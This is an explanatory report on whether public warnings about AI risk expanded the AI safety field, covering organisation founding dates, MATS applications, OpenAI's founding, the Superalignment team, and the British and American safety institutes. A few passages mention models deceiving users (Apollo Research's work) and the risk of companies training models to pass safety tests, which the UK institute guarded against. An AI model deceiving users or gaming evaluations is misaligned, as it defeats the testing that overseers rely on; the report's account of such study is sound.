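A small cluster of new organisations appeared in 2016, about when one would expect them if people had started planning during the first wave. Few new technical research groups followed until 2021. The big increase came in 2021 and 2022, and almost all of it must have come before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Grants from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund were plentiful in those two years, which explains the increase better than any public warning does. The number of new technical groups fell in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement.

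The founding dates of the policy and advocacy groups fit the second wave much better. Four were founded in 2022, seven in 2023 and 11 in 2024. At least three of the 18 founded in 2023 and 2024 are government offices, but the number still rose without them. The increase makes sense because the 2023 signatories mostly asked for action by governments.

McAleese compiled the lists in 2025, so the table probably leaves out groups that opened in, say, 2017 and closed two years later, which makes the early years look emptier than they were. He records only three closures in the technical list and has no column for closures in the other list, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Some dates are doubtful. For instance, he puts Truthful AI in 2016, when its founder, Owain Evans, was still at Oxford.

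The lists show how young the field is. Groups founded in 2023 or later have about 40 per cent of the staff in both lists. Technical groups founded from 2015 to 2020 have only about 16 per cent of the technical staff, even with OpenAI included.

### Which groups grew out of earlier work

Many of the groups that opened after a warning had a founder, a parent organisation or a grant before the warning. The table lists the main examples among non-profits and universities.

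| Organisation | Opened | Roots before that wave of warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | none as an organisation |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | October 2016 | Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, helped to set it up |
| AI Now Institute, New York | November 2017 | none in AI safety |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | 2018 | grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute |
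| Apollo Research, London | May 2023 | founder had a grant for AI safety research in 2022 |
| METR, Berkeley | 2023 | began as a project of the Alignment Research Center |
| Center for AI Policy, Washington | 2023 | founder began training in AI safety in summer 2022 |
| ControlAI, London | 2023 | founder came from Conjecture, a safety company started in 2022 |
| PauseAI | 2023 | none known |
| AI Futures Project, Berkeley | 2024 | founder had worked on AI governance at OpenAI |
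| LawZero, Montreal | June 2025 | none as an organisation |

Of the new organisations, CHAI is the strongest candidate for a product of the first wave. Stuart Russell was already giving warnings in May 2014, so he didn't need persuading, but he lacked money for a centre. Open Philanthropy provided about $5.5 million in 2016, after the first wave had helped to change Karnofsky's mind. The warnings therefore probably helped CHAI by influencing its funder.

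The Leverhulme Centre received one of the few large early grants from outside the small network of AI safety donors. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in every discipline, announced the ten-year grant of £10 million in December 2015. But the centre also works on ethics, culture and the nature of intelligence, so most of its staff wouldn't count as AI safety researchers under a narrow definition.

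*Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey of how AI researchers had influenced policy, lists CHAI and the AI Now Institute among the research groups founded by the AI community. AI Now studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, were worried about those harms rather than about machines escaping human control. It would therefore be a mistake to count AI Now as an effect of Hawking's or Musk's warnings, even though it opened in the same period.

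CHAI has lasted ten years. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, still lists it among the active research institutes, alongside much newer ones such as Resolution. CHAI has 10 to 18 technical staff, which makes it smaller than several groups that opened in 2023.

Two of those newer groups test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR started inside the Alignment Research Center, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, and became independent later in 2023. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their users. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and then studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He started research with a grant in 2022, paused his doctorate, joined a training programme early in 2023 and founded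 Apollo that spring. *Superintelligence*, a book from the first wave, may well have been the reason, but the extinction statement can't have been, because Apollo launched in the same week.

The 2023 letters are more likely to have affected the advocacy groups. PauseAI campaigns for the kind of halt that the March letter demanded, and McAleese puts its staff at 20 FTEs. ControlAI lobbies for restrictions on superintelligence. Their founders could have acted on the news about GPT-4 alone, but the March letter gave them a demand that thousands of people had already endorsed.

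### Three organisations that closed or changed course

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after almost 19 years at Oxford. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* instead links the closure to a controversy in 2023, when a racist email Nick Bostrom had written in the 1990s became public. That can't be the whole explanation, since the hiring freeze began more than two years earlier.

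The university controlled whether the institute could hire, so the institute closed even though it had published the most influential book of the first wave and donors were still willing to support it. A university can give a young field respectability and students, but it can also close a centre for reasons unrelated to the importance of its subject.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is still open but no longer puts research first. In January 2024 its leaders said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that they would focus on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. They had also found people more willing to listen than before. McAleese records this as the end of a 10-person technical group and the start of a five-person advocacy group. In this case, the new attention to AI risk in 2023 may have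 slightly reduced research capacity by making public campaigning look like a better use of MIRI.

The Center for AI Policy lasted about two years. Thomas Larsen, who had worked at MIRI, founded it to lobby Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

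A former member of its staff has given several reasons for that. He said the center hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two of its founding team early on after disagreements about strategy. He also blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard, and estimated that less than 3 per cent of AI safety money went to advocacy. Funders reasonably worried that a clumsy lobbying group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. He later gave more weight to the center's own mistakes, after other people who knew the funders told him they mattered more than he had thought.

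Larsen stayed in the field, and MATS's website lists him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project. The New York University alignment group that McAleese marks as closed in 2024 was Sam Bowman's, and he now works on safety at Anthropic. Counting closures therefore overstates the loss of capacity when people move elsewhere in the field, although a new employer doesn't always let them continue the same research or train students.

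Losing funding is the main threat to most of the newer groups. CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre belong to universities, and the Leverhulme Centre had ten years of funding from a general charity. Many of the non-profits depend on Coefficient Giving and a few other donors, and haven't yet had to survive a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities.

### Training programmes

MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months, has published unusually good data on its applicants. Stanford students started it in 2021, and it first took open applications in summer 2022. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicant numbers since 2024, and Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives the number for 2023. The 2022 number is an estimate based on a cohort of about 31 fellows and an acceptance rate of 33 per cent.

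| Programme | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | about 95 |
| Summer 2023 | 461 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Applications to MATS grew fastest between the summers of 2022 and 2023, rising about fivefold. ChatGPT and the pause letter both came out in that period, so these figures can't separate their effects. MATS was also new and becoming better known. For summer 2023 it advertised on Twitter and through a popular YouTube and TikTok presenter, although its staff wrote in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that they had "yet to see a massive influx" from those sources. It also advertised more to AI safety student groups, which had recently grown.

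The largest increase in absolute numbers came in 2026, three years after the letters. A burst of interest caused by the letters alone should have faded after a year or two, so the timing fits better with growing interest in AI itself, or with training programmes and student groups that recruit every year.

Application counts also overstate the number of new people. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before.

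The number of people who become AI safety researchers has grown much more slowly. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that "deployed research talent" was growing by a quarter each year, mentor applications by half, and fellowship applications faster still. The acceptance rate fell to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. By January 2026 MATS had 446 alumni, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

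So by 2025 MATS was no longer limited by a shortage of interested people. A new warning could double applications without adding any researchers if the number of mentors and jobs stayed the same. Kidd thinks the answer is more founders and training programmes. One critic replied that typical MATS participants had been getting worse, and that half of participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd denied this and said that measures of technical ability had consistently improved. They disagree partly because Kidd wants people who can run experiments, while the critic wants people who think hard about the larger danger.

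It is also unclear how much difference the training makes. Of the alumni who answered a MATS survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But fewer than half of alumni responded, and 30 per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend, so they might have entered the field anyway. MATS could learn more by comparing its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected, but neither it nor any of 16 similar programmes had published such a comparison when an outside evaluator checked in 2026.

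BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers. Without application numbers from before and after March 2023, its record can't show whether the letters had an effect.

### Many applicants and empty posts

Employers describe the same imbalance that MATS does. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Yet some jobs stayed empty for months, and one candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team.

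The interviewees had different explanations. Some recruiters said many applicants had used AI to write CVs that matched the job too perfectly, and then couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Other recruiters found plenty of strong candidates. Applicants thought employers were too afraid of hiring the wrong person and preferred people who already knew the community and its vocabulary.

Five of the interviewees said that public discussion of AI risk was now reaching people well outside the field. They also said that job losses in government, charities and large technology companies had put many experienced people on the job market at the same time. The 670 applicants probably included both people who were worried about AI and people who needed a job. These accounts are from 2026, and there are no matching figures for job postings or applicants in 2022, so it is unclear when the field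 began to attract so many people.

The supply of researchers is still growing. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone working on AI safety in 2025. She thought the field was instead short of senior mentors, grantmakers and people who can run organisations. If she is right, another public warning would help most by bringing in experienced people, who seem to be treated badly in the current hiring process.

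### The network that built the field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) give famous scientists a much smaller role in their explanation of the field's growth. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This community sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Its members bring its ideas with them when they take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

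The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and eventually takes a job at a company that builds language models. Kidd's path was similar. He co-organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, took an early online course on AI safety and joined the MATS pilot. He then went to a workshop in California, where he met Karnofsky and many of his future colleagues. By late 2022, before the second wave of warnings, he was helping to run MATS.

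*The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation funded by Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team among the four main influences on their careers. However, the foundation was partly checking the results of its own grants, and it probably reached people close to its network more easily than others.

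Ahmed and colleagues also credit the FTX Future Fund with helping to bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022, which fits with how many technical groups opened that year. Growth continued after the fund collapsed, which suggests that by then the community could survive losing a major donor, at least while Open Philanthropy remained.

Others doubt that the community is as unified as this account implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer expected, including on how AI might cause a disaster and what to do about it. This weakens the claim about shared beliefs more than the claim about recruitment, since people who disagree could still have come through the same student groups with grants from the same foundation.

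When a newspaper described Open Philanthropy's support for student groups in 2023, its staff replied that less than 5 per cent of the nearly $500 million it had spent on AI and related causes over eight years had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. But university groups are cheap to run, so a small share of the budget could still have brought in a large share of the people.

Transformer explains the close network more sympathetically. Until recently, most academics considered the subject "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, so people who cared about it had to find their own money and train each other. They could also work much faster than a university. But a few donors and friends can decide which ideas get attention, with little outside criticism. Transformer is itself a product of this system, since its main funder is Coefficient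 Giving.

*Superintelligence* shows why the network and the warnings are hard to separate as causes. Bostrom wrote it at an institute inside the network, the press made it famous, and student groups were still giving it to new members years later. Hobbhahn might never have received a copy if the book had been obscure, or if nobody at his university had handed it out.

The network's influence may now be weakening as AI safety becomes an ordinary research subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the subject was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A student who finds a supervisor there may never read the forums or attend a workshop in Berkeley, and would probably not be on McAleese's lists.

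## Company laboratories and government bodies created after warnings

Companies and governments can spend far more than the donors and student groups that built most of the organisations described so far. Since 2015 both have promised large sums, citing the dangers of AI as a reason. The first such promise came on 11 December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory whose backers had committed $1 billion.

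### Why OpenAI exists

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI could do enormous good, but that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people built or used it wrongly. The founders wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern it, including Musk, Bill Gates and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman was also planning an open letter about regulation, but he thought it should wait until the laboratory was under way.

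At the trial in April 2026, Musk gave a more personal explanation. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the jury, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Page, a co-founder of Google, supposedly meant that Musk favoured humans over the digital life of the future. Musk placed this conversation in 2015, but his biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before any of the public warnings. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before their legal dispute, but they support Musk's main point that he and Altman were worried about Google.

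The first wave of warnings gets limited credit for the laboratory. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, which may well have strengthened their concern, but Musk was giving warnings himself by October 2014. His speeches and his laboratory probably came from the same worry, so the speeches may not have led to the laboratory.

By March 2024, OpenAI's non-profit had raised only about $135 million of the announced $1 billion, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. At the launch, the founders said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the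 $1 billion in the next few years.

### Counting a laboratory that builds AI

Even $135 million is more than 11 times what Farquhar estimated the whole AI safety field had spent from 2014 to 2016. Whether to count it as safety spending depends on what OpenAI's staff were doing. In an early mission statement, OpenAI described a full-time staff of 60 researchers and engineers, all dedicated to building safe artificial general intelligence. Farquhar, writing for AI Impacts, thought that OpenAI probably had the equivalent of between half a person and one and a half people working on safety at the end of 2016. The mission statement is undated, so the two figures may be a year or so apart, but the gap is large enough to show that almost everyone at OpenAI was trying to make AI more capable.

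The founders saw no contradiction in this because they thought that if somebody was going to build very powerful AI anyway, it was safer for careful people to build it first. This reasoning could also lead people to hurry. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at a tense staff meeting in February 2018, Musk seemed determined to pursue artificial general intelligence aggressively because he feared that another company would get there first and misuse it (reported in The American Bazaar, 2026).

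On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the next day. Some of the money donated out of fear of AI therefore went toward competing with DeepMind on pay for the researchers best at building AI.

An acquaintance wrote to Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI's plan to publish its research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied to Musk and others that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding. OpenAI's researchers did develop safety methods, but a race followed ChatGPT, and people still disagree about whether OpenAI made the world safer.

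A single total of "money moved by warnings" would be close to meaningless, because the warnings may have moved money into building AI as well as into safety. Musk paid for most of FLI's 2015 grants. If the first wave gets credit for those grants because it influenced Musk, it should also get credit for part of OpenAI, to which he donated several times what FLI's first grant round spent. The same thing happened in the second wave, when Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

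OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk presented himself as a defender of AI safety, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026).

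The non-profit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation. One of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the foundation's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). So the first wave of warnings may eventually have produced an enormous endowment for safety work, through a company that most of the people who gave them would not have wanted to create.

### The first safety teams

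DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, had a larger safety team than OpenAI. Farquhar estimated that it had three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had about as many as OpenAI. By the highest estimates, the three laboratories together had no more than seven people working on safety. MIRI had seven research fellows and was still the largest technical group in the field.

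Several of the companies' new safety researchers came from MIRI, FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so counting company teams alone would overstate how much research capacity was added. The move could still be worthwhile, because a researcher inside DeepMind could experiment on advanced systems and talk every day to the people designing them. Farquhar allowed that the same person might conceivably be ten times as valuable there, but he had no measurements, and the non-profits lost colleagues who were very hard to replace.

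The founders of DeepMind signed the January 2015 letter, and their company hired safety researchers the following year. The letter may have prompted the hiring, but the founders were already concerned enough to attend the Puerto Rico conference and might have hired the researchers anyway.

### A government programme before the 2023 letters

The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine-learning systems, which at first looks like a response to the second wave, offered $20 million, half in 2023 and half in 2024. Open Philanthropy paid $5 million of this.

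The 2023 letters could not have caused the programme. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, announced it online on 28 February 2023, a month before the pause letter and three months before his organisation published the extinction statement. He wrote that it had taken a year of negotiation, so the talks also began well before the release of ChatGPT.

A researcher already committed to AI safety and a foundation already funding it had offered to share the programme's cost, and a government agency agreed. This did not require a public warning from anyone famous. The first wave of warnings may have helped indirectly by helping to bring Open Philanthropy into the field. The programme came out in February, before the 2023 letters. If it had come out in June, most people would probably now count it among their effects.

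The programme was small by the agency's standards. The agency spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, and it contributed $7.5 million a year to the programme for two years. The programme might not have happened without Open Philanthropy, which covered a quarter of the cost, though the agency might have paid for a smaller one alone.

### How Britain's £100 million became safety money

The British government's AI Security Institute is the large public body that the second wave most plausibly helped to create. It grew out of a plan that predated both 2023 letters and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

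In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, drafted a memo on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" and warned that Britain would otherwise depend on foreign companies. It discussed dangers including disinformation, biased answers and AI that could write code to exploit security flaws, but it didn't mention people losing control of AI. According to ML@CL, a Cambridge machine-learning group whose members contributed to the work, the council wrote to the science minister about large language models that month.

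The UK government announced a taskforce in its foreign and security policy review of 13 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter. On 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million. According to its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to computing infrastructure for large AI models and purchases for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers often mentioned safety and reliability, mainly as a way to help businesses and the public trust and use the technology.

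By 18 June the plan had changed to make safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international AI safety summit in the autumn, according to the UK government's announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The budget was still £100 million.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | AI Council urges ministers to build national capability |
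| 13 March 2023 | Government announces the taskforce |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Late March | Pause letter |
| 24 April | Government commits £100 million, mainly for capability and adoption |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak about the dangers |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
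| 12 June | Sunak cites the warnings in a speech |
| 18 June | Taskforce turns towards safety research |
| 2 November | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute |

The warnings may well explain what happened to the taskforce's money between April and June, though they can't have caused the taskforce itself and there's little reason to think they caused its budget. No AI release in those eight weeks was nearly as startling as ChatGPT or GPT-4, whereas the warnings became much more frequent and came from more senior people. Sunak cited them on 12 June, telling a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

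TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) has the most direct evidence that a warning had influence. Two people with knowledge of the May meeting told the magazine that Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That can only be the extinction statement. If their account is right, one sentence from a small non-profit reached a head of government and shaped what he asked.

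But the meeting took place six days before the statement appeared. Sunak may have heard about the statement in advance, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or the sources may have merged two conversations when they looked back more than a year later. Either way, the account shows that people close to the meeting associated the policy with the statement, but it doesn't prove that the statement changed the policy.

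Sunak describes the meeting differently. In a 2026 interview with The New York Times, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled the three chief executives telling him that AI was improving faster and faster and would seriously affect national security, employment and the work of the state. He said the speed had surprised even them. If he is right, he was persuaded by a private conversation about progress in AI with people who also had a commercial interest in good relations with his government.

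His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, put the most emphasis on the release of ChatGPT, which she called "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. The document includes some experts' fear that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, but no mention of any open letter.

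Critics proposed lobbying as another explanation. Byline Times (2023) described links between the taskforce and effective altruism, such as the role of Paul Christiano, one of FLI's 2015 grantees. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and had lived with Holden Karnofsky, who was by then advising Christiano's non-profit. The links are real, but they are weak evidence that lobbying influenced ministers, because Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board only in September 2023, after the government had changed its priorities.

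Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce, is a better example. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI", and in June the government put him in charge of £100 million of public money. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The essay may have brought him to ministers' attention, but so could his business career or his annual reports on the state of AI.

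Without the warnings, Britain would probably still have had a £100 million taskforce, but one that spent much more of its time on hospitals and schools. The letters don't deserve credit for the whole sum, because Hinton's resignation, the private meeting and Hogarth's own views also pushed the taskforce towards safety during the same few weeks.

### What the institute has done with it

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the institute took over its research and its testing of AI models. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the work on uses of AI in public services stayed in the technology department. Without that work, the institute was easier to count as a safety organisation than the taskforce had been. The UK government also promised the institute priority access to a new supercomputer.

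Getting access to the companies' models was harder. Sunak announced in June 2023 that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access", but nobody had agreed what that meant. According to TIME, officials first asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets. The companies refused, and officials later admitted in private that asking had been a mistake. They settled for testing the models remotely, on the companies' computers. In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, so that their staff couldn't study the questions and train a model to pass.

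By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public release. It has since grown well beyond the original promise. In May 2026 The Star put its government backing at £360 million and its staff at roughly 100, close to a tenth of the number of people McAleese had counted in the whole field a year earlier. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has also put more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers.

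The institute was renamed under a Labour government, after Sunak's Conservatives lost the 2024 election. It has outlasted the prime minister who created it, which is a reasonable test of whether a warning has left lasting research capacity. Many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there, where most can earn up to £145,000 a year. Some already worked on AI safety before they joined, however, and not all of them stay. Geoffrey Irving, for example, came from Google DeepMind and now leads Resolution, the new research organisation with the $160 million grant.

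The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and its staff say that companies fix the problems it reports. But it has no power to stop a release, doesn't learn how companies train their models, and keeps many of its results private. Outsiders can see that Britain has paid for a great deal of testing, but they have much less evidence about whether the testing made AI models safer.

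### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. They wanted to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so their share of the total would shrink as the company bought more.

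OpenAI's promise was still one of the largest that any company had made to safety research, and it lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent of compute.

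OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team that autumn. Rosie Campbell, who worked on it, testified in May 2026 that its job had been to think about the risks of artificial general intelligence, particularly the danger of a few companies controlling too much of the technology. The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony says that this team and Superalignment both ended late in 2024, but Superalignment ended earlier. OpenAI let team members look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell didn't see one that would let her continue the work, and she left. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, so they presumably expected her to criticize OpenAI. But her description of a company turning from research to products fits what Leike had written two years earlier, when he had no part in the lawsuit.

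The public warnings probably did little to bring about Superalignment. Altman signed the extinction statement and approved the team within a few weeks, and both may reflect what he and his colleagues thought at the time. Leike had already been working on the control of AI for years. The team's fate is more informative, because it shows that a company can promise computing power while public attention is high and drop the promise when it needs that power for something else. No donor or government could enforce the 20 per cent pledge.

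People can stay in the field after their team is closed. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he led similar research, and OpenAI still has people working on safety. But the safety teams remain small relative to the companies. McAleese's 2025 figure for Google DeepMind's safety team is eight to ten times Farquhar's for the end of 2016, though the company had also grown many times larger.

### Two funds of $10 million

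The companies also promised money to outside researchers in the autumn of 2023. On 25 October the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. The fund was mainly for evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI followed on 14 December with $10 million in Superalignment grants for universities, students, non-profits and independent researchers.

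The first announcement came a week before Sunak's summit, at which all four companies wanted to look responsible. The summit is therefore more likely than the letters to have prompted it, though the letters may have helped bring about the summit. Researchers could do a good deal with a few hundred thousand dollars, but the sums were tiny for the companies. The two funds together came to 0.2 per cent of the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in the same year.

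Neither fund became a lasting source of support. OpenAI dissolved the team behind its grants five months after announcing them, and the Forum's fund now appears to be winding down.

### The American institute

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, led to an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency. The US government presented the institute during the British summit at Bletchley Park, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. It was far weaker than its British counterpart, which TIME estimated in January 2025 had about ten times its budget. TIME also described the American institute's offices as mouldy.

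The order came several months after the 2023 letters, but the best-documented influence on it is a think tank, the RAND Corporation. The Daily Beast described the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND, which had accepted millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The article is hostile to everyone involved, and RAND's contribution doesn't show that the government would have acted differently without it. If the account is broadly right, though, a committed donor's money helped shape policy through expert advice, which could have happened without any public letter.

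In August 2024 the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute, which many people had expected to close, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. Britain's £360 million (about $480 million) isn't an annual budget, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the American body is clearly much smaller, even though most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

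Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. At least one followed the British example quite closely. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. Australian officials could copy a working institute without having read an open letter. If the warnings did turn Britain's taskforce towards safety in the spring of 2023, some of their largest effects may be in other countries, where people are unlikely to look for them.

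## Publication counts

The signatories of the January 2015 letter asked for more research, so counting research papers is an obvious way to look for an effect. AI safety research has grown, mostly after 2023. The counts are much weaker evidence about the first wave, because every major branch of AI research began to grow faster at about the same time.

### How to count safety papers

Bibliometrics is the study of a subject through counts of its publications. A researcher first chooses where to look, such as a large database of journals or the accepted papers at a few leading conferences, where much of the best AI research appears. The researcher then defines AI safety and finds the papers that fit, using either a list of search terms or a language model that reads each title and abstract. Counting those papers by year is easier than the earlier steps.

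AI safety research has no settled definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, had to write its own because the subject has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading repositories, as ETO explained in *How we define AI safety tools*. The definition is broad and goes beyond existential risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The themes in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. Using this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 per cent of all AI research.

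In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted only 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. They included only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. Both totals are reasonable answers to different questions, but anyone who quotes one without its definition could be wrong by a factor of 20.

Search terms can also inflate publication counts, because a word like "alignment" can mean giving an AI system the right goals or lining up two images. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a list of 114 safety terms on papers they had already sorted by hand. The terms found 91 per cent of the safety papers, but they also picked up 41 per cent of the papers on other subjects. Roytburg and Miller then ran this list and a similar one for AI ethics over 102,329 papers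 from 12 conferences. Of the 11,831 papers that matched, a language model rejected nearly half.

Even when a language model classifies the papers, somebody still has to define the categories. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27 per cent of them also counted as safety in the newer study. Most of the others went into separate classes for reliability or general machine learning. Researchers seem to agree much more on what AI ethics is, since both studies' classifications agreed for 81 per cent of the matched papers in that field.

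### The rise after 2015

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote the best early history, *AI safety*. They searched three databases for work published from 1985 to 2019, and adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. This check can't show how many relevant papers they missed. They found a significant increase in research since 2015.

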